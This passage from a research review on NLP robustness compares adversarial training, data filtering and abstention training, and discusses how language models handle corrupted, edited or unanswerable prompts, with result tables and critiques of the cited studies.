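The text gains are smaller, at one to two points, but appear on all four shifts in the table. Results were mixed on STS-B, where models rate how similar two sentences are. A model trained on video captions, for example, became slightly worse on image captions with both kinds of adversarial training. Recent sources remain positive overall. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, reports that FreeLB improves generalisation in most scenarios, and *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) reports a benefit for audio.

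In Wang and colleagues' tests, FreeLB slightly lowered accuracy on human-written edits that change the correct label. The same kind of training can therefore help on a new genre while making a model less sensitive to small changes in meaning.

### Four methods on the same three tests

Most of this work measures either OOD accuracy or resistance to attacks. Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized but not Robust?*, measured both, along with accuracy on data like the training set. They compared standard training on one dataset with four other methods:

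- Multi-source training adds other datasets for the same task.
- Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples. For text, they used EDA.
- Debiasing changes the training method so that the main model relies less on shortcuts, much like the methods that use a biased model trained on corrupted input.
- Filtering uses an algorithm called AFLite to remove examples that simple classifiers find easy, on the theory that these contain shortcuts. It kept only 10% of the data.

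The NLI model was RoBERTa, trained on SNLI. The question-answering model was BERT, trained on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and tested on six other datasets. The image models were trained on 10,000 MNIST digits and tested on house numbers, synthetic digits and digits with coloured backgrounds.

Each cell gives accuracy on the original test set, then on new data, then on text altered by six kinds of automatic edit. For question answering, accuracy means exact match. The paper plots the attack results for the digit models as curves, so the last column has only two numbers.

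| Training | NLI | Question answering | Digits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 89.6 / 61.7 / 79.7 | 63.8 / 32.9 / 59.5 | 98.4 / 46.0 |
| Multi-source | 87.8 / 63.3 / 80.0 | 65.1 / 42.7 / 61.0 | 98.5 / 47.4 |
| Augmentation | 87.2 / 63.1 / 80.0 | 63.8 / 32.4 / 60.5 | 99.3 / 53.2 |
| Debiasing | 81.8 / 63.4 / 80.1 | 64.6 / 34.3 / 60.6 | 98.9 / 68.7 |
| Filtering | 62.6 / 65.8 / 64.3 | 49.6 / 21.4 / 47.4 | 95.3 / 33.7 |

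Filtering had the sharpest trade-off on NLI, where it gave the best OOD accuracy of any method but lowered accuracy by 27 points on ordinary SNLI items and 15 points on edited ones. On question answering and digits, it did worst on every measure.

Even the OOD gain on NLI is narrower than it looks. The average covers ten test sets, three of which are the categories of HANS. Averaging those separately gives:

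| Training | Three HANS categories | Seven other tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 46.1 | 68.4 |
| Multi-source | 50.8 | 68.7 |
| Augmentation | 50.7 | 68.5 |
| Debiasing | 51.2 | 68.6 |
| Filtering | 59.6 | 68.4 |

All of the gain from filtering, and nearly all of the gain from the other methods, comes from HANS. The standard model scored only 28.2% and 21.7% on two HANS categories, well below chance for a two-way choice, so these figures probably cover only pairs where the premise doesn't entail the hypothesis. If so, a model could score higher just by answering "entailment" less often, and the table wouldn't show any losses on entailed pairs.

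Most of the accuracy that filtering loses on edited text comes from lower accuracy in general, although Gokhale and colleagues conclude that filtering significantly harms robustness. The edits reduced the standard NLI model's accuracy from 89.6% to 79.7%. The filtered model unexpectedly scored slightly higher on edited text than on ordinary text, which gives little reason to think the edits caused its errors. On question answering, the edits lowered the standard model's score by 4.2 points and the filtered model's by 2.2.

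A search-based attack is a better test of robustness because it starts from examples the model gets right. By this measure, filtering made the text models only slightly easier to attack. On NLI, the attack needed an average of 53.6 attempts to fool the standard model and 51.1 to fool the filtered one. On question answering, the averages were 19.6 and 19.2.

The digit experiments give stronger evidence against filtering. Filtering lowered accuracy under all ten attacks that Gokhale and colleagues tried. On new kinds of digit, models trained on the filtered sets also did worse than models trained on random samples of the same size, so the harm there comes from which examples the filter removes as well as from having fewer of them. Gokhale and colleagues don't report the same control for text.

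### Different winners for different tests

The other three methods cause less damage, but their ranking also depends on the test. In question answering, adding datasets raised OOD accuracy by almost ten points but raised accuracy on questions edited as attacks by only 1.4. EDA lowered OOD accuracy by 0.6 points and raised accuracy on the edited questions by 1.0, so whether it improves on standard training depends on which of the two is measured.

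EDA's effect on accuracy under attack also depends on the kind of edit. In NLI, training on EDA's word-level changes improved accuracy on three kinds of edit, including EDA itself (from 72.0% to 74.1%) and synonyms from WordNet (from 77.0% to 80.2%). But accuracy fell on three others, including swapped characters (from 81.3% to 77.7%), and the average rose by just 0.3 points. Invariance to one kind of harmless edit didn't carry over to all the others. Joshi and He similarly found that training on one kind of label-changing edit didn't help with others.

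For digits, the method that worked best on new domains trains the model to give the same answer when a random filter alters an image's colours and textures. It raised OOD accuracy by nearly 23 points because it taught the model to ignore colours and textures, which are what differ between the datasets. The method that worked best against attacks searches for changes that increase the model's loss, so it trains on something close to the attacks. The paper is inconsistent about whether the colour-and-texture method also helped against attacks. It reports an improvement in one place but omits images from its list of tasks where debiasing improved robustness.

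Gokhale and colleagues trained digit models on between 10% and 100% of the data and found positive correlations between out-of-distribution accuracy and resistance to attacks. But more data improves both, so this doesn't show that improving one by some other means would improve the other.

OOD generalisation and adversarial robustness therefore need to be assessed separately for any training method, including sensitivity training. Edits that change the correct label need a third test, which this comparison leaves out. A model that keeps more correct answers after harmless edits may also keep more of its old answers after an antonym has made them wrong, as models trained with SAFER do.

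## Large language models and edits that matter

Most text experiments so far used models the size of BERT or RoBERTa, fine-tuned for a single task. People now mostly use much larger models without training them on the task first. These models could have different faults, and correcting those faults could have different effects.

### Accuracy without nouns

Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021), in *NLI Data Sanity Check*, deleted whole classes of words from NLI items. With all nouns removed, a BERT model's accuracy on MNLI fell only from 83.7% to 69.8%. A RoBERTa model's accuracy on the first round of ANLI fell much further, from 73.8% to 43.7%. In 2022, Talman's group extended the experiment to other GLUE tasks and found that the loss in performance varied a lot between tasks.

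Talman and Chatzikyriakidis returned to the question in November 2026 with eight large language models. To compare models that start from different accuracies, they calculated the share of above-chance performance that survives an edit:

R = 100 · (accuracy on edited text − c) / (accuracy on intact text − c),

where c is the accuracy of random guessing. For example, a fine-tuned RoBERTa model scored 87.8% on intact MNLI items and 72.8% without nouns. Guessing would give 33.3%, so R = 100 · 39.5 / 54.5, or about 72.

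| System | R without nouns, MNLI | R without nouns, ANLI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 72 | 24 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 14 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 23 |
| Grok 4.7 (reasons first) | 43 | 38 |

Every system that answers directly kept more of its performance on MNLI than on ANLI. Size made little difference. The larger of the two OLMo models, which were trained on the same data, kept only slightly more of its performance on each benchmark.

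Damaged text also pushed models towards a single answer, which lowers accuracy even if the model still has the information it needs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of the MNLI items without nouns, and its raw accuracy would put R at 22. For most of the language models, the researchers corrected for this by subtracting each answer's average score before picking the highest, which raised DeepSeek's R to 49. They had no answer scores for Mistral Large 3 or Grok 4.7, so those two models may have kept more than the table shows.

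Grok 4.7, the only model tested that reasons before answering, kept about as much of its accuracy on ANLI as on MNLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis advise caution because this result rests on the raw accuracy of one model on 400 items per task. They leave open whether other reasoning models would do the same.

### Shortcuts or memorised test items

Memorisation does not seem to explain models' results on MNLI, even though the benchmark has been online for years. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the public training data of an earlier OLMo model for 13-word sequences from each benchmark. They found matches for the premises of 72% of the items in ANLI's first round but only 21% of MNLI's, although models hold up much better on MNLI. They also compared results on items with and without a match, for four models and several edits. Only seven of the 80 differences were statistically significant,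 and those seven went in both directions. Chance alone would produce about four.

The 368 newly written items are stronger evidence. With nouns removed, R was 50–75 on items in MNLI's style and 37–57 on items without MNLI's best-known cues. With only nouns and verbs left, R was 42–59 on the MNLI-style items and 62–74 on the others for the seven models tested. Grok 4.7 also had a higher R on the MNLI-style items when nouns were removed, but it wasn't tested with only nouns and verbs. The two sets differ in more than their cues, since the items without the best-known cues have longer hypotheses. For most items, only one volunteer checked the label.

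Low sensitivity to corruption can therefore reflect the test more than the model. For example, OLMo 3 32B looks insensitive to missing nouns on MNLI but very sensitive to them on ANLI. Every model scored at least 93% on the intact cue-free items, so these models can draw the inference without the cues.

If so, making a model more sensitive to corruption may not fix anything. In the 2021 experiments, corruption reduced one MNLI pair to the premise "To be sure, not all are" and the hypothesis "Every single is a". BERT correctly answered "contradiction", and a person would probably guess the same, because "not all" conflicts with "every single". Training a model to withhold its answer here would teach it to ignore real evidence. The model may also use such cues mainly when it has no better evidence. In that case, changing how it responds to corrupted text would not change how it handles intact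 text. Sinha and colleagues saw this result on ANLI after training on shuffled pairs.

The cues may still matter somewhat on intact text. OLMo 3 32B scored 93.6% on intact MNLI items whose label a simple classifier could guess from the hypothesis alone, and 87.4% on the rest. But the guessable items could also be easier for other reasons.

In 2021, Talman and colleagues did the opposite, rewarding a model for answering corrupted text as if it were intact, and saw no visible harm. They trained BERT on MNLI plus eight damaged copies, each missing one class of words, and kept the original labels even though the damaged text often made no sense. Accuracy rose by 0.35 points on the matched genres and 0.56 on the mismatched ones. Such small gains could be noise, and the larger dataset apparently meant about nine times as many training steps. But if learning to answer damaged text itself caused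 poor generalisation, accuracy should have fallen.

Prior knowledge can also make a model look insensitive to its input. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis gave six models yes/no questions from BioASQ without the passages that contain the evidence. They report this comparison for five of the models, which kept 64–89% of their above-chance performance, most likely because they had already learned the biomedical facts in training. This helps a user who wants the right answer, but it is a fault if the user asked what a particular document says.

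### Programming problems with missing and reversed words

A model that writes programs can similarly use the prompt or rely on what it learned in training. Ismailov and Asanova edited 50 problems from LeetCode, a site of programming exercises, and collected 11,853 programs from six models. Each problem went through up to ten rounds of one kind of edit. They ran every program on the original problem's tests. They also repeated each experiment with a neutral function name in place of the descriptive one.

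| Edit | Programs passing the original tests | The same, with a neutral function name |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Words deleted | 85% | 65% |
| Ordinary words replaced with technical terms | 56% | 46% |
| Key words reversed, such as "max" to "min" | 46% | 34% |

The paper's main claim is that models still pass in 85% of cases after losing 90% of the prompt. That is roughly their success rate on the unedited problems, where they failed 8–15% of the time. However, the 85% appears to be an average over all the rounds of deletion. The paper also describes each round as deleting 10% of the remaining words, so ten rounds would remove only about 65%. The deletion results come from three models that don't reason before answering.

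A model that passes after so much deletion isn't clearly making a mistake. A function name such as "countSegments" reveals most of the task, and a programmer given that name and a garbled description might reasonably write the obvious program, though another would ask what the description was meant to say. Ismailov and Asanova required code in every reply, so the models couldn't ask.

The reversed words are a better test of undersensitivity because they change the task. The 46% of programs that still passed seem to come from prompts with one to ten accumulated changes. After ten changes, fewer than 30% of programs passed for most of the non-reasoning models, so the share after a single change was probably above 46%. Some of the programs that passed may be correct, since nobody checked that each altered problem required a different program.

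Reasoning before answering didn't help. On prompts with technical terms, the reasoning models reused the old solution four percentage points more often than the other models. On reversed words, the difference was 1.6 points and not statistically significant. One reasoning model wrote that a problem was now about "morphemes", the smallest units of meaning in a language, but still produced the usual program for splitting text at spaces.

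*MATH-Perturb* (2025), a mathematics benchmark, avoids the weakness of grading with old tests. It altered 279 of the hardest problems in the MATH dataset so that the original method no longer works. All the models tested did worse on the altered problems than on the originals. Many of their errors came from applying a familiar technique without checking whether it still suited the problem. Including the original problem and its solution in the prompt could make this worse.

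### Fine-tuning on corrupted prompts

Some researchers use invariance training to make language models less sensitive to corruption, so that they recover the right answer from a damaged prompt. Garg and Beck (2026) did this in *Spontaneous Context Restoration* with a small transformer that continues number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. Corrupting some of the numbers doesn't change the correct continuation, because the rest are enough to determine the rule.

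The original model's accuracy fell to 50% when 40% of the numbers were corrupt. After the model was fine-tuned on sequences with half of their numbers corrupt, its accuracy fell to 50% only when 90% were corrupt. Its accuracy on intact sequences barely changed, from 0.999 to 0.997. Heavier corruption in training was worse in both respects. Training at 70% improved tolerance of corruption by less and reduced accuracy on intact sequences to 0.922, and training at 90% reduced it to 0.600. This may be because the model learns to give all the numbers too little weight when nearly every one is wrong.

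The results do not show whether the fine-tuned model still detects a real change of rule. A model that has learned to treat unexpected numbers as errors might not detect that a sequence has started rising by three instead of two.

Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on corrupted text had less consistent results. It generally helped, most clearly on questions about SQuAD passages, but no single level of corruption worked best. The gains on multiple-choice questions were smaller. Garg and Beck call all of these corruptions label-preserving because they protected the correct answer in the SQuAD passages and the options in the multiple-choice questions. This creates two problems at high levels of corruption:

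- In a SQuAD passage with most of its other words deleted or replaced, the protected answer stands out. A model could learn to copy whichever phrase has survived.
- If every word of a multiple-choice question is gone, the remaining text doesn't determine an answer. A model that still picks the right option is guessing or using what it knows about the options.

Training on such examples could therefore reward undersensitivity.

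Garg and Beck also found that a simple classifier could tell corrupted prompts from intact ones almost perfectly, using internal representations from the earliest layers of five pre-trained language models. As with word-order information in BERT-type models, a model may represent the corruption but still answer as if the prompt were intact.

Another classifier used the first layer to predict which corrupted prompts the model would get wrong. Flagging the riskiest 10% caught between 16% and 33% of the failures, depending on the model. A system could ask the user to check those prompts without retraining the language model. Most failures would still go unflagged, and the model would have answered between 23% and 42% of the flagged prompts correctly.

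### Rewarding "I don't know"

Sensitivity training for large models mostly teaches them to abstain. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) studied reinforcement finetuning, which rewards a model for correct final answers. If all the training problems have answers, a wrong guess earns no less reward than "I don't know", so the reward never favours abstaining. After this training, the four models in the study almost never refused unanswerable maths problems.

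The researchers used another language model, o3-mini, to make competition problems unanswerable, for instance by deleting a condition. In one original problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers starting from 1, then erases one, and the remaining numbers average 35 7/17. The erased number must be 7. Without the condition that they start from 1, the numbers could also run from 27 to 44, with 37 erased. A model with ordinary reinforcement finetuning answered 37 to the edited problem, while a model trained on such edits answered "I don't know".

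Song and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with problems edited this way, and rewarded the model only for answering "I don't know" to those. Each cell below gives the result of ordinary reinforcement finetuning, then the result with the edited problems included. AMC 2023 is a set of 40 competition problems.

| Model | Unanswerable maths refused | Unanswerable factual questions refused | Accuracy, grade-school maths | Accuracy, AMC 2023 |
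| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% / 81% | 1% / 94% | 90% / 88% | 55% / 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% / 85% | 9% / 99% | 90% / 85% | 57% / 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% / 79% | 1% / 70% | 83% / 79% | 15% / 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% / 4% | 16% / 35% | 80% / 80% | 57% / 47% |

The maths problems in the first column come from a separate, human-labelled dataset, so the three larger models learned more than how to recognise o3-mini's edits. The factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, differ even more from the training data. Song and colleagues conclude that the models learned to reason about the limits of their own knowledge.

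The evidence for that conclusion is incomplete because all five of their answerable test sets consist mainly of maths problems, so they don't measure how often the models refuse factual questions that do have answers. A model that refuses 99% of unanswerable factual questions might have learned to recognise them, or it might refuse most factual questions. Tran and colleagues found both effects in smaller models, which ranked answers better after training on unanswerable questions but also abstained too readily.

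The reward encourages some unnecessary refusals. Suppose a model estimates a 10% chance that a hard problem is unanswerable, and a 10% chance of solving it if it is answerable. Refusing earns an average reward of 0.10, slightly more than the 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 from answering. Mistakes in the data also encourage unnecessary refusals. Two of the researchers checked 300 of o3-mini's edits and found that about 13% had not worked as intended, and some of those problems may still have had an answer.

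This could explain the lower scores on AMC 2023, although the paper describes the drop in accuracy as minimal. But Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score dropped the most on that test, and the model refused almost no unanswerable maths problems, so something other than refusals must explain its drop. The test has only 40 problems, so the drop could be due to chance.

### Abstaining in new domains

Other attempts to teach abstention have transferred less well. *When Silence Is Golden* (2026) trained models on questions whose answers depend on dates, then tested them on other kinds of question. Supervised fine-tuning on the easier questions made models abstain correctly somewhat more often on the other kinds, but reinforcement learning made them overconfident. The paper concludes that abstention is hard to generalise. Its results may differ from Song and colleagues' because of the training data, the reward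 or the missing test of answerable factual questions.

How often a model abstains also depends on the kind of unanswerable question. *TIAR* (2026) compares abstention methods across six kinds. With R-Tuning, an existing method, Llama-3.1-8B abstained on 95.7% of questions whose answer nobody knows, but on only 45.6% of questions with a false premise. A model that seems good at abstaining would therefore often fail to abstain when an edit adds a false assumption to a question.

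*Abstain-R1* (2026) uses Song and colleagues' unanswerable problems to train a small model to abstain, then ask a question or name the missing information. The first stage of training uses about as many answerable questions as unanswerable ones, to keep the model from refusing more often. Asking for a missing condition is better evidence that the model noticed the change than saying only "I don't know", which it could also say because the problem looks hard.

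For models that take images or sound, researchers hide part of the input instead. *Omni-Perception Policy Optimization for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning* (2026) hides part of the video or audio and trains a model to weaken the claims that depended on the hidden part. Wang and colleagues trained models in a similar way on partly hidden images, which improved their scores on visual reasoning tests. When the researchers examined the models' mistakes by hand, they found that errors from misreading the image had fallen by 30.5%. This suggests the models used the image better, rather than just learning to react to hidden patches.

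*Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) proposes training a model to be less confident wherever small, harmless edits change its answer. The paper reports accuracy gains on edited text for question answering, NLI and topic classification. These results are weak evidence, because the paper describes the datasets only in general terms and doesn't name the model. The proof that the method limits errors under the worst edit also fails, because it replaces the effect of the worst edit with an average over many edits, which can be smaller but never larger.

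Very little direct evidence shows whether teaching a large model to notice meaning-changing edits makes it harder to attack. The closest evidence comes from Srivastava and colleagues' reward models, but they trained the models for both sensitivity and invariance, and tested them on fixed sets of prompts. A direct test of abstention training would keep rewording a solvable problem, without changing its answer, until the model answered wrongly or refused. None of Song and colleagues' eight test sets includes such an attack.

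### Tests that can still detect an improvement

Such experiments also need tests that current models don't already pass. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023), Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues fine-tuned 19 models with up to 13 billion parameters and tried 101 pairs of training and test sets from recent papers. For 14 pairs with OOD test data, at least one model scored above 90% on ordinary test data and at most three points lower on the OOD data. Those pairs leave little room for a training method to show an OOD gain. For example, models trained on MNLI now generalise well to both its mismatched genres and SNLI.

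The table shows the best score on each of the remaining, harder tests among models that reached at least 85% on their ordinary test set. PAWS-QQP contains pairs of questions that share most of their words but often differ in meaning.

| Test | Best score | Points below the same model's ordinary score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews edited to change the label | 94.5 | 2.1 |
| SNLI pairs edited to change the label | 82.9 | 9.2 |
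| HANS, lexical overlap | 98.9 | −6.8 |
| HANS, subsequence | 70.3 | 21.9 |
| ANLI round 1 | 66.0 | 26.1 |
| ANLI round 3 | 49.6 | 42.5 |
| AddSent | 84.1 | 9.7 |
| PAWS-QQP | 50.9 | 42.2 |

The film reviews are close to solved. BERT needed training on edited reviews to reach 95.1% on them, but a better pre-trained model now comes within a point of that after ordinary training. Edited NLI pairs, ANLI and PAWS-QQP are more useful tests because small differences in wording still cause many errors. On contrast sets, an 11-billion-parameter model also remained far less consistent than its ordinary scores suggest, and reasoning step by step didn't help.

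Attack success rates have a different problem, because they count a changed answer as a successful attack even when the edit changed the correct label and the new answer is right. Gupta and colleagues had GPT-4 relabel attacked MNLI items and found that three of five common attacks changed the correct label about 40% of the time, and a fourth did so more often. These rates are approximate because an estimated 10–20% of GPT-4's labels were wrong.

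They propose counting an attack as successful only if the model is wrong about the edited text and a separate detector fails to flag the edit. For one GPT-2 model on MNLI, this lowered TextFooler's success rate from 94.9% to 6%. Much of that fall probably comes from the detector, which was trained on TextFooler's edits. The detector also wrongly flagged 6.6% of genuine MNLI items. An attacker who knew about the detector could search for edits that fool both it and the model, so 6% is likely too low.

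The correction for changed labels matters even without a detector. Suppose a synonym attack edits 100 items and changes the correct label of 40. If a model changes its answer correctly on those 40 and keeps its answer on the other 60, it has made no mistakes, but the attack success rate, as usually measured, is 40%. For a model that never changes its answer, the rate would be 0%. Sensitivity training could therefore raise the reported attack success rate by making a model more accurate.
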